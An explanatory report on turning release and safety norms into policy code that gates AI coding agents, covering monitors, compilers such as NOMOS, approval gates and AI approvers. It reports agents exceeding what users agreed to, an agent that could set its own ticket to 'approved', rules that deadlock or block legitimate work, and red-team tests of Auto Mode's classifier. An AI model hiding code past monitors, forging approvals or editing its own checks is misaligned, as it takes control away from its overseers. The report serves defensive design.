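These proofs rely on a description of what each command does, which Tether must first produce. It runs the command on a disposable layer over the file system, holds back its network requests, and infers from operating system activity what the command read, wrote and sent. If the engine approves, Tether makes the changes permanent. The proofs do not cover this inference. The researchers had an agent try to get past the monitor and fixed the gaps they found.

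Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Claude Code in which a model reviews commands before they run. Both had to judge recordings of agents doing realistic software work:

| Monitor | Harmful recordings blocked (of 344) | Harmless recordings wrongly blocked (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode with its default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy in its instructions | 89.2% | 3.5% |

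Auto Mode sometimes gave different verdicts on the same recording. But the comparison favours Tether, because it includes only recordings in which Tether can model every action and the researchers had refined their policy by running it on recordings from the same benchmarks. They estimate that 28.2% of the recordings in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require a judgement about content. For example, an agent that hides malicious code in a file it is allowed to edit breaks no rule about where data may go.

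A rule can be wrong even when the engine's decisions are repeatable and proofs about the engine hold. Suppose the shop keeps its prices in a folder called `config`, but the testing rule covers only `src`. An agent can then change a price after the last test run and commit it, and the engine will allow this every time. Palumbo and colleagues state that FORGE's guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor, the monitor receives accurate facts, and the policy expresses what its writers intended.

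## Who writes the rules, and how text becomes code

Whether a policy expresses what its writers intended depends on who wrote it and on how they got from a sentence to code.

### Knowledge, authority and skill

Turning the release norm into a rule requires someone who knows how the norm works in practice, someone with the authority to decide what it will require from now on, and someone who can write it in a language such as Rego. At the shop, the release manager knows which failing tests people ignore. The head of engineering decides whether agents may release anything at all. A platform engineer, who maintains the tools all the product teams share, can write Rego. In a team of five, one person may do all of this, but that is rare in a larger company.

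A rule can go wrong if any of these people is missing. Working alone, a platform engineer will probably get the syntax right but forget the unreliable test, and the release manager may write a sentence that no program can run. If the two write the rule together, they may decide something they don't have the authority to decide, such as whether a second agent counts as an independent reviewer.

Governments have the same problem when they turn legislation into software. *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023) concludes that such a project needs expertise in the relevant area of law, in interpreting statutes and in programming. These experts still lack the authority to settle what a statute means, which in Australia belongs only to the courts. Australia's "robodebt" system matched data automatically to find supposed welfare overpayments. Its code contained legal errors, and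 the government raised hundreds of thousands of debts that people did not owe. The class action ended in a settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues) mentions other flawed translations of law into software that ended children's healthcare and led to fraud charges against innocent people.

### Four possible authors

Compliance staff are well suited to writing rules for norms that come from outside the company. They know about obligations that engineers may never encounter, such as the terms of a contract with a bank. They also have to answer to the auditors, and they have no release deadline to meet by loosening a rule. But they are usually not involved in the engineering work, and may not know that a rule about "deployments" misses files that an engineer copies to the server by hand.

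Platform engineers do know this, because they run the systems that enforce the rules. They can also write a rule once for forty teams, which saves work and keeps the teams consistent. They know much less about each product, such as what counts as an outage for the checkout page in December.

The best argument for letting product teams write the rules is that they know the exceptions and are delayed when a rule wrongly blocks their work, so they are able and motivated to fix a bad rule quickly. But they also want their own releases to go out, so a team that is free to rewrite the approval rule may do so when the rule is holding up a release.

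Using agents is the cheapest way to write rules. Datla and colleagues, whose pipeline extracts rules from policy documents, estimate that an experienced annotator needs five to eight minutes per rule. At that rate, the 140 rules in Microsoft's responsible AI standard would take 12 to 19 hours. The pipeline processed the document in one to three hours for about $6.50. An agent can also draft a rule as soon as something goes wrong, while people still remember the details. But the agent has no authority over the norm, and it may later have to obey the rule it wrote.

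The company can reasonably write the few rules whose breach would hurt people outside the team, and leave the rest to product teams. Agents can draft rules for both, as long as someone with authority over the norm understands and accepts the draft. Understanding it can be difficult because there is usually more than one way to encode a sentence.

### The same law, different code

People used to think of encoding law as literal translation, a view that recent research questions, according to Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024), in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches*. The release norm shows why. "No production release without passing tests and the release manager's approval, except in an emergency" fits both of these versions:

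```
A: allow if (tests passed and manager approved) or emergency
B: allow if tests passed and (manager approved or emergency)
```

Version A lets an emergency release skip both the tests and the approval, while version B lets it skip only the approval. The versions disagree in two of the eight possible combinations of the three yes-or-no facts, both of them emergencies with failing tests. A team could use either version for months without noticing which one it had.

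Even a speed limit leaves room for interpretation. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports on the presentation of an experiment by Greg Conti, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues, and the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability* describes the results. The researchers recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute and asked 52 programmers, working separately, to write software that issued tickets. The programs' output ranged from no tickets to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. The programmers had to decide whether a long stretch of speeding was one offence or hundreds, which the law had never needed to specify because police officers don't take continuous readings. Officers also tend to follow a tacit norm of overlooking speeds a few miles per hour above the limit.

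Witt and colleagues tested people with legal training. Three research assistants encoded parts of Australia's Copyright Act in a language made for legal rules. In the first week they worked separately. At the start of the second week they spent two hours agreeing on the basic terms, meaning statements that can be true or false, such as "copyright subsists in the work". They then encoded different sections of the Act separately. The researchers measured how much of the code each pair of coders had in common, first as submitted and then after tidying up superficial differences such as verb tenses and the format of names:

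| What the coders had in common | Week 1 | Week 2, after agreeing on terms |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as submitted | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Rules, as submitted | 0% | 1.01% |
| Terms, after tidying | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, after tidying | 16.85% | 38.72% |

Some of the remaining differences are harmless. For a right that applies to works "other than a computer program", one coder wrote a single rule containing "not", and another wrote a general rule with a separate exception that overrides it, but both versions give the same answer. Other differences could matter in court. One coder combined "research or study" into a single term, although an Australian court had considered the two separately. The Act also lists matters to which "regard shall be had", and one of the three coders did not encode this as an obligation.

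With only three coders, and different sections each week, the experiment cannot establish how much the meeting helped. A follow-up, *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025), trained two groups of four law students in Dhaka to use a step-by-step method on much the same sections. The groups agreed on 86.7% of rules while the researchers monitored them, but on 18.05% when they worked independently, or 37.5% counting rules with the same meaning as matches. The independent work again covered different sections, so the monitoring may not explain the whole gap.

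Cristani, Governatori and colleagues are more optimistic in *Explainability by design* (2025). They trained 30 people, kept the 14 who passed a test, and had them encode seven texts from Italian criminal and private law. The coders also encoded short scenarios, and a program applied the encoded law to them. The average error rate was about 6%, and the researchers conclude from this that legal coding is reliable. They acknowledge that the rate would rise if different people encoded the law and the scenarios. The work was slow, at about two hours a page.

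These results are compatible because differently written rules can still produce the same decisions in ordinary cases. All of Cristani's coders agreed that a spoken agreement to buy a set of knives was a sale. They disagreed about a man who poisons the brother who has abused him for years, because one coder thought the abuse amounted to provocation and should count in the poisoner's favour. Emergencies are probably more like the poisoning case than the knife sale.

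To check its own rules, a company can have two people encode the same norm separately and then run both versions on the same cases. Somebody with authority decides the cases where the results differ. For the release norm, that person would have to decide only whether an emergency release may go out with failing tests.

### Compiling a policy into rules

A language model that encodes a policy also has to interpret it, and it can make mistakes that no human coder would. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured how often this happens. NOMOS is a compiler, a program that translates from one language into another. It turns a written policy into rules that allow or block an agent's tool calls, in four passes:

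1. **Parse.** Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses and records the section each one came from.
2. **Extract.** A language model proposes candidate rules for each clause. It can only fill in the form "block when this condition holds", using conditions from a fixed list. The compiler runs this pass five times because the model's answers vary.
3. **Resolve.** Ordinary code checks whether each candidate can work with the available tools. It repairs some and rejects others, then keeps those that a majority of the five runs produced.
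4. **Materialize.** The compiler writes out the final rules, each with the sentence it came from, and a report of every repair and rejection.

People still do part of the encoding. They write the list of conditions, such as "the cabin is basic economy", and the code that tests each one. They also record which tools can satisfy each condition and what information it needs. The Resolve pass uses these records and the tool descriptions, so it needs no further input from a model.

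Yu and colleagues ran NOMOS on the policies from simulated customer service for an airline and a retailer, the setting in which Palumbo and colleagues had tested FORGE. The retailer's policy requires the agent to authenticate the user at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookups that perform the authentication, so no conversation could proceed. A human reader understands without being told that the lookups must be exempt.

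The checks found five kinds of defect:

| Defect | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) | What the compiler does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 | Exempts that tool |
| The rule requires the user's confirmation just to look something up | 5 | 0 | Limits the rule to tools that change something |
| The condition needs information that the tool call does not contain | 8 | 1 | Removes the tool from the rule |
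| No available tool can ever satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 | Rejects the rule |
| The rule covers all tools, and the compiler cannot narrow it down | 11 | 2 | Rejects the rule |

The compiler repaired or rejected 29 airline candidates (37%) and seven retail candidates (13%). After it merged duplicates and dropped candidates without a majority, ten airline rules and five retail rules remained.

Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks for a separate batch of candidates. Eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and three of the five retail rules could not work. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes. It produced an authentication rule for the airline, which has no authentication tool, and this rule would have refused every tool call.

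The compiler checks each rule for deadlocks separately, so it can miss a deadlock between two rules. Suppose one of the shop's rules blocks the test run until a release ticket exists, and another blocks opening a ticket until the tests have passed. Each rule makes sense alone, but together they prevent every release.

### Fewer violations, and what counts as one

Yu and colleagues then compared an agent that had the policy only in its instructions with one that also had to pass NOMOS's checks. They counted how many of the agent's changes to bookings, orders and accounts broke the policy:

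| | Changes made | Changes that broke the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, instructions only | 353 | 66.3% |
| Airline, with NOMOS | 116 | 2.6% |
| Retail, instructions only | 611 | 30.8% |
| Retail, with NOMOS | 582 | 6.9% |

The researchers counted violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, since using the compiled rules would have biased the count in their favour. The airline agent made far fewer changes with NOMOS, but the share of conversations in which it completed the task without breaking the policy rose from 32.4% to 47.6%.

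Most of the refusals concerned confirmation, which the policies require before certain changes. NOMOS requires a new confirmation for each change, even if the customer has already agreed to a list of three. If one "yes" is instead taken to cover the whole list, the airline agent's violation rate without NOMOS is 36.8% instead of 66.3%, and the retail agent's is 13.6% instead of 30.8%. With NOMOS, the rates under this interpretation are 2.6% and 5.3%, so the rules still help a great deal. But nearly half of the airline agent's apparent violations depend on how the researchers interpret the confirmation requirement, much like the tickets in the speeding experiment.

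Violations can also get through when a clause never becomes a rule. Of the 40 retail violations that NOMOS let through, 21 involved two clauses that the compiler had not encoded, one about where refunds may go and the other about exchanging an item for itself.

The agent completed 47.6% of tasks with the compiled airline rules and 42.8% with the 16 rules the researchers wrote by hand. Yu and colleagues put little weight on this difference, but it supports letting a model write the first draft.

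### Replaying old work

A rule can satisfy every check in the Resolve pass and still be wrong. Yu and colleagues found an example while developing NOMOS on a third policy, for a telephone company. The policy told agents to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The model reversed the condition and produced a rule that blocked payment requests for overdue bills.

The researchers caught the mistake by replaying the rule over transcripts of an agent working without any rules, using only conversations in which it had completed its task. For each combination of rule and tool, they counted how many of the agent's calls the rule would have refused. This rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests, above the 90% at which NOMOS flags a combination for repair. The same condition would have refused none of the 44 calls to a tool that restores suspended phone lines, so it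 was worth keeping there.

Replay needs no new model runs because the recordings already exist. The shop could likewise test a new rule against last year's releases. If the rule would have blocked most of the releases that went well, someone has probably encoded it wrongly.

Subtler mistakes can go undetected. The airline's policy bars customers from changing basic economy flights but lets them change the cabin if they keep the same flights. Both changes use the same tool, and the compiled rule blocked that tool for all basic economy bookings. The researchers identified four cases where it refused a change that the policy allows. Replay had not flagged the rule, and comparing it with the researchers' hand-written rules did not reveal the error because those rules contained the same mistake. Replay also cannot test a rule for a situation that never came up, such as the first release during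 a payroll run.

### Generators, critics and solvers

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) use one model to draft rules in Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services, and two critics to review them. The "hard" critic is ordinary software that checks for syntax errors, references to things that don't exist, contradictions and rules that can have no effect. The "soft" critic is a language model that judges whether the code matches the original text. The drafting model revises the rules in response to both.

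Mondl and colleagues tested the generated Cedar policies on recordings of agents that handle electronic medical records, using an 88-rule safety policy from earlier research. The earlier researchers had encoded 23 of the rules by hand. In one set of 300 recordings, the hand-coded rules found violations in 23.0%, while the Cedar policies blocked 57.7%. Mondl and colleagues attribute the difference to the Cedar policies' wider coverage of the safety policy.

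This may be true, but the figures do not show that the additional blocks were correct. Across the three sets of recordings of ordinary tasks, agents tried to change a record in 259 runs, and the Cedar policies blocked 253 of them. A policy that blocked every change would have scored higher. The safety policy is stricter than anything the benchmark originally required, so many of the blocked runs may have broken it. But Mondl and colleagues measured coverage, not whether agents could still do their work. They warn that developers who face overly narrow policies may turn off the protection altogether.

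Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, give the model less say. In their system, also called ActGov, a model only proposes rules. It works from descriptions of the tools, recordings of harmless tasks, which reveal rules that are too strict, and records of successful attacks, which reveal missing ones. A program called a solver then searches for a counterexample, meaning a situation in which the proposed rules would permit something that a stated safety requirement forbids. In slightly simplified notation, it tries to satisfy:

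```
∃ r, v:  Possible(r) ∧ Policy(r, v) ∧ ¬Safe(r, v)
```

Here `r` is a combination of facts and `v` is a decision to allow or deny. The solver uses the formula to look for a possible situation `r` in which the policy returns a decision `v` that breaks the safety requirement. If it finds one, the rules go back for revision. If it can show that none exists, administrators review and confirm the rules before they take effect.

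### What a proof leaves open

The solver's answer covers every combination of facts in its description, which no set of test cases or old transcripts can match. But it depends on the safety requirement that somebody wrote. The two versions of the release rule give different results depending on what the team asks for:

| Safety requirement | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| "A release never goes out with failing tests." | Fails: an emergency release can skip the tests | Holds |
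| "In an emergency, a repair can always go out." | Holds | Fails: the rule blocks a repair whose tests fail |

Both requirements seem sensible, but neither version satisfies both. The solver can find the situation in which the requirements conflict, but it cannot determine which one the company meant. If the engineer who wrote version A also writes the safety requirement, she will probably use the same interpretation in both, and the proof will succeed.

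More elaborate methods have the same limit. Yu and colleagues describe VeriGuard, a system that proves that generated policy code satisfies a formal contract. But somebody has to interpret each policy to write its contract.

A proof also takes the facts as given, but ActGov relies on a language model for some of them at runtime, such as whether the address in an email came from an untrusted document. A rule's meaning can change before it reaches the solver. Datla and colleagues report that their pipeline sometimes dropped qualifiers or blurred the difference between "may", "should" and "shall". If a recommendation became an obligation, a solver would not detect the change unless the result contradicted something else.

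Human annotators also have trouble with some of this. On scales where 1 is perfect agreement, Datla and colleagues' annotators reached 0.83 on whether a passage contained a rule, but only 0.63 on whom the rule applied to. With a rule about releases, for example, annotators might disagree about whether it covers only agents or engineers too.

### Who may change a rule

Once someone with authority has accepted a rule, the company has to prevent others from changing it without that authority. It can do this by keeping rules in layers. Company-wide rules go into central settings, in a place where neither engineers nor agents can edit them. A team's own rules go into its repository, next to the code they govern. An agent can add rules for its own session. An action needs permission from every layer:

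```
allowed = allowed by company ∩ allowed by team ∩ allowed by agent
```

The sign `∩` means the overlap between sets. Adding another layer can shrink the overlap but never enlarge it. As in ActPlane, an agent can therefore add restrictions to itself but never remove the ones it inherited.

An agent can usefully restrict itself. Before reading a document from an unknown supplier, it could give up the ability to send email for the rest of the session, so that any instructions hidden in the document can do less harm. It could also give a helper agent access to one folder instead of the whole repository. These restrictions should end with the session, because an agent can also choose bad ones, such as blocking the command that runs its tests.

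Reviewers can't always tell from the text whether a change adds a restriction. A new line may be an exception to a ban, and in a system that denies whatever no rule covers, every new "allow" rule gives the agent more freedom. Progent, a system that Yu and colleagues compared with NOMOS, uses a solver to classify each policy update as narrowing or widening what the agent may do. A company could let narrowing changes take effect after an ordinary review and require the norm's owner to approve any widening change. The ordinary review still matters because an overly restrictive rule can stop a team from working.

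Team rules in a repository need extra protection because agents edit files there all day. Code-hosting platforms can require a named person's approval for changes to particular files, so the shop could require the release manager's approval for changes to its release rules. The policy engine must also load the approved version of those files. If it reads them from the agent's working copy, an agent that deletes a rule stops being bound by it before anyone reviews the change.

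If the release manager can't read Rego, her approval of a code change means little. It would help to show her how the change affects real cases, for example that the new rule would have allowed three releases last year that the old one blocked. She can judge those releases without knowing the language.

### When a team rule and a central rule conflict

Many conflicts between layers are easy to resolve because the stricter rule applies, as it does within one policy engine. If the shop team lets agents publish small text changes without approval, but the company requires approval for every release, the agents need approval.

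Conflicts between rules are harder to resolve when the company requires something that the team forbids. Suppose a central rule requires teams to release critical security fixes within 24 hours, but the shop team bans releases during its weekend sale. On Friday evening, two hours into the sale, an agent has a critical fix ready. The fix has passed its tests, and the release manager has approved it.

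The policy engine blocks the release because the team's layer does not allow it. The agent obeys every refusal, and by Monday the company has missed its own deadline by two days. The team has overruled the company, which is the opposite of what the layers are for. This can happen because layers of permission represent what an agent may do but do not represent what it must do, such as meet the company's deadline.

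The language that Witt's coders used deals with this by ranking rules. If two rules lead to opposite conclusions and nobody has ranked them, the program reaches no conclusion. If somebody has, the higher-ranked rule wins:

```
company_security_fix >> team_sale_freeze
```

If two rules require contradictory conditions for the same tool, NOMOS removes the tool from both rules. The tool stays usable, but neither rule restricts its use any longer, which would be a poor outcome for a tool that releases software to production.

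The ranking belongs in the central settings, and only someone with authority over both rules should write it. It should also be narrow. It can lift the sale ban for fixes that the security team has classed as critical, but still require tests and approval. Otherwise a team could release anything during the sale by calling it a security fix.

Software can find some of these conflicts before they cause harm. Datla and colleagues' pipeline includes an optional solver check for rules that require and forbid the same thing in overlapping circumstances. If the shop had run such a check when the team added its sale ban, the head of engineering could have resolved the conflict in advance. Without a ranking, the engine should at least return "ask" on Friday evening and send the question to someone who can decide for both the company and the team.

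## Approval gates and change management

If the policy engine returns "ask" on that Friday evening, the company needs to know which replies count as approval. The release norm requires the release manager's approval, but a program could treat a thumbs-up in a chat channel or a click by the engineer running the agent as equivalent.

### What counts as approval

Approval means that an authorised party agrees to one identified change before it takes effect. Several other things resemble it:

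| Event | Example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Review | A colleague reads the code and points out a bug | A decision by someone with the authority to make it |
| Notification | A chat message announces that a new version is going out | Anyone's agreement |
| General permission | "Feel free to release small fixes this week" | One identified change |
| Permission prompt | Claude Code asks the engineer running it whether to execute a command | An authorised party, if the decision belongs to someone else |

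GitHub, a code-hosting service, separates review from approval for its AI reviewer, Copilot. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), each Copilot review of a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready. The assessment alone does not count towards the approvals a repository requires.

A permission prompt is easy to mistake for approval because the agent's action waits until the engineer clicks. Her click is enough approval for a command that affects only her own machine, but it should not be enough for a production release. The agent works for her, so she is in effect the release's author, and approving it herself would give her control of it from end to end.

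Models also mistake consent to one action for approval of a related one. In a test described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Auto Mode, Claude Code's model-based check on commands, let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

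### A release gate in practice

Anthropic has published an example of an approval gate for an insurer's customer portal. The portal has development, staging and production environments, and agents release to each one through its own tool. A hook runs before every release and applies these rules, simplified here from the original script:

```
development:    allow
staging:        allow if the pipeline is releasing from main
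                otherwise ask the person running the session
production:     allow if the change ticket is approved
                      and names exactly this version
                otherwise deny
anything else:  deny
```

For staging, the prompt tells the person running the session to approve only if she owns the release. Nobody can answer a prompt in an automated pipeline, and Claude Code treats an unanswerable prompt as a refusal. The gate therefore lets the pipeline release from main, the shared code branch, without a prompt. Someone has already approved the merge into main, and that approval also covers the release.

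Suppose the shop uses the same gate, and its agent wants to release a repair to the checkout page as version 4f2c9e1:

1. The agent calls the production release tool without a ticket number. The hook denies the call and explains that version 4f2c9e1 needs a change ticket with the release manager's approval.
2. The agent passes this on to the engineer, who opens a ticket. The release manager approves it.
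3. The agent calls the tool again with the ticket number. The hook looks up the ticket and checks that its state is "approved" and its version is 4f2c9e1.
4. Both are correct, so the hook allows the release.

If the script cannot start or takes too long, Claude Code blocks the release.

Version control calculates the string 4f2c9e1 from the contents of the commit, so any edit produces a different string. Without the version check, the agent could get approval, then correct a spelling mistake and release code that the release manager had never seen. The correction would probably be harmless, but a serious error could get through in the same way. GitHub similarly cancels a pull request's approval when someone adds new commits.

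Anthropic warns that the gate works only if the agent cannot write to the records that the gate reads. An agent that can edit tickets could set the state to "approved" itself, even without malicious intent. It can infer from the refusal that it lacks only an approved ticket, and changing the state may be the quickest way to get one and finish its task. The version field needs protection too, because an agent that can change the version on an approved ticket can transfer the approval to another release. The agent must also be unable to use the release manager's account.

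The script leaves some of the shop's norm to other systems. It reads the approver's name but does not check whether that person is on a list of release managers or also wrote the change. It does not check test results either.

Anthropic points out further gaps that remain even if the hook is in central settings. The script identifies production by the server's name, but whoever adds a server chooses its name, so one called "deploy-dev" could point at production. An engineer can also change the script's result by altering the environment it runs in. Anthropic recommends that the production server also check the ticket.

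### The case for a human approver

A gate like this guarantees at best that the release manager agreed. The argument that her agreement makes the release safer has four premises:

1. She reads the request.
2. She understands the change well enough to recognise a problem.
3. She has the time to do so.
4. She is able to refuse, and willing to.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This rate alone doesn't show whether they read the prompts, because most probably concern harmless commands that a careful reader would approve too. To test whether users catch dangerous commands, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with Claude Code. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. The testers refused it in 143 cases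 (13.6%), while Auto Mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures to explain why it was making Auto Mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had nothing of their own to lose, and an engineer whose own database is at stake may well read the prompts more carefully. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the evaluation was about the prompts.

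Other evidence suggests that inattention is common in real work too. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they "often" or "very often" approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

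Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code were about as likely as the others to often approve some type of action without close review (61% versus 67%, a difference that was not statistically significant). A company therefore cannot assume that developers who review code carefully also read approval prompts carefully.

Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have contributed to it because heavy users may hear about more incidents and face more prompts. The data are self-reported, and the percentages may not hold for developers in general because the researchers recruited mainly through LinkedIn and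 a paid survey platform and discarded 380 of 583 submissions, most of them for implausibly fast completion.

In the survey, 55% of developers found it difficult to review large or multi-file changes, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code. DORA notes that members of a central approval board may also be too far removed from a change to understand its implications.

The information an approver sees may matter as much as her expertise. Developers who inspected diffs, which list the exact lines a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve certain actions, including destructive commands and changes to production settings, without close review. The diffs may not be the cause, since careful people may both inspect diffs and read prompts. But Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives a developer something concrete to check, which seems right. A release manager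 can't judge a release from a ticket that contains only a version number. She also needs to know what changed, which tests ran and how to undo the release.

Human approval becomes harder to sustain as requests accumulate. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. In a survey, 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code agents produce. If a shop's agents propose 60 releases a day and the release manager spends ten minutes on each, reviewing them takes ten hours a day.

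People who tire of prompts also switch them off. 62% of Claude Code users have used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks skipped. A release manager can't switch off a gate her company controls, but she can approve changes faster.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed how financial firms managed technology changes in 2019. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021) reports that change advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed. Kosli, a software company critical of such boards, quotes the FCA as saying that some boards did not reject a single change that year. The FCA suggested that the boards may coordinate changes, as flight control coordinates traffic, more than they check quality.

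The boards may still have prevented some bad changes. A team that expects a refusal can fix or withdraw its proposal before the meeting, and neither would count as a rejection.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. A plan describes the whole task before the agent does the work, so the user can judge whether it fits her purpose and change it easily. The release manager usually reviews a finished release that somebody is waiting for. If she has doubts about how agents approach payment code, she will probably find it easier to raise them when reviewing a plan.

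### Do approval boards prevent failed changes?

Research for DORA's 2019 *State of DevOps Report* found no evidence that organisations with a more formal, external review process had a lower share of failed changes. The data instead supported the hypothesis that heavy approval processes lead teams to release larger batches less often, which is associated with more failures. A batch of forty changes can fail in more ways than a single change, and when something breaks, the team has to work out which of the forty caused it.

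These are correlations, and failures could be causing the heavy approval processes. DORA observes that organisations often add approvals in response to unstable systems. Organisations with many failures could therefore have heavy approval processes even if the approvals helped a little. The result is still hard to reconcile with the expectation that a board will produce a large improvement.

The FCA's review covered more than a million changes. About 98.4% caused no incident, but according to the FCA, failed changes accounted for a quarter of all high-severity incidents. Major changes were twice as likely as standard ones to cause an incident, even though boards gave them attention. The FCA attributes this to the complexity of major changes, so the higher rate does not show that the boards made them worse. Firms that released frequently had proportionally fewer incidents from changes, and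 so did firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for over a year.

*The New Change Management*, by the research firm Forrester, is more favourable to the process as a whole. It found that effective change management was strongly correlated with better system availability. It also argues that people misread DORA's comparison of centralised and decentralised approval as evidence against change management. The correlation would be less impressive if companies rated their own processes, because a company with few outages is likely to call its process effective. Forrester does agree with DORA about boards, finding that sending every change to a board had no correlation with availability, business results or the share of changes that failed.

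These sources provide evidence against sending every change to a committee outside the team, but little evidence about approval by a release manager who knows the product and considers one release at a time. None of the three compares similar changes with and without that kind of approval, and the FCA and DORA figures date from 2019, before agents were writing much of the code.

### A person and a classifier together

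A company that trusts neither a tired engineer nor a model might use both, so that a dangerous command runs only if both of them miss it. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands and the classifier missed 11.0%. If their errors were independent, the share that got past both would be:

```
0.864 × 0.110 ≈ 0.095
```

That is 9.5%, hardly better than the classifier's 11.0% on its own.

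The actual result was slightly worse. The classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and Anthropic reports that the testers refused only six of those, so both missed 110, or 10.4% of the total. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. Presumably some commands look harmless to both people and models, so a second reader of the same text adds less than the multiplication suggests.

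In real use, the classifier and the engineer who approves commands would also influence each other. An engineer who knows that the classifier has already passed a command may read it less carefully. But if the classifier handles routine commands and she gets two prompts a day instead of two hundred, she may read those two properly. The experiment didn't test either effect, because the testers worked without the classifier.

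The classifier's miss rate depends on the actions it is checking. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, stress-tested it for Anthropic by inserting artificial attacks into recordings of coding sessions. According to Anthropic, the classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after improvements. Apollo withheld some of the attacks from Anthropic, and the improved classifier caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed. The attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would ordinarily do, so 7% does not estimate the miss rate in everyday work. The 17% from the 52 real cases is a closer estimate, but it comes from an earlier version and a very small sample.

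False blocks were rare. The earlier version blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with Auto Mode. Since users chose their own mode, the two groups may have been doing different work.

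For ordinary commands on an engineer's machine, all this favours the classifier over repeated approval prompts. But Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The testers' failure to notice a bad command among dozens of good ones is only weak evidence that a release manager would miss a bad change, because a release manager considers a few tickets a day, knows what each is for and is accountable for the result.

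### Models as approvers

Software companies used to treat automated approval as a loophole. GitHub (2022) added a setting that stops its automation service from approving pull requests, because a user could otherwise have a script supply the required approval and merge a change that nobody else had reviewed. When Anthropic launched an AI reviewer for pull requests, it said in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that the reviewer would not approve them because "that's still a human call".

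GitHub and Anthropic both now offer AI approval of pull requests. Since September 2026, an administrator can let Copilot give approvals that count towards a repository's approval requirement. This is off by default, and the administrator can limit it to certain files. *Introducing Claude Ship* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes two new agents. One repairs pull requests and is designed not to approve or merge them. The other, Claude Approvals, applies a policy kept in the team's repository and can approve routine changes if the policy allows it.

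OpenAI's more limited option for Codex has a model answer the permission requests that would otherwise go to the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The model can approve only actions that a user could have approved, and the limits on what Codex may do without asking stay the same. Because the model only answers permission prompts, it would not replace a release manager.

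It is less clear whether an AI approver satisfies segregation of duties. Suppose an engineer has one agent write a change and another approve it. The code-hosting software records an author and a different approver, so its check passes. But the engineer is the only person involved, so she may still control the whole process.

She does control it if she can do any of the following:

- edit the policy that the approving agent applies
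- run the approving agent again until it agrees
- add text to the change that persuades it

If other people own the policy and the system prevents the other two, a dishonest engineer can no longer push a change through alone, so the approving agent gives some real protection. An auditor could still reject the arrangement if the regulation requires a person to approve changes.

Segregation of duties also helps catch honest mistakes, especially when the approver does not share the author's blind spots. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the blogger paddo (2026) objects to the Claude Code team at Anthropic using Claude both to write most of its code and to review it. In paddo's own logs, a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. These logs cover only one developer's work and do not show how many of the bugs a second review by Claude would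 have found. Even so, they give teams a good reason to try a different model as reviewer, which is inexpensive.

Anthropic's own figures look better. Between June and September 2026, the Claude Code team more than doubled the number of changes it merged, while the share it later reversed fell by over 40%. (If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reversed 20% more changes in total.) But Claude's review is only one layer of the team's process. The commentary *When code review starts looking like test infrastructure* (claudenews, 2026) points out that the team may also have become better at choosing low-risk work for its agents.

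Accountability is a separate problem. Smith (2026) observes in *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests* that Copilot cannot be fired and does not carry the accountability that a human reviewer does when something breaks. A company can partly address this by making a named person responsible for whatever the AI approver lets through, which gives that person a reason to check how well it works.

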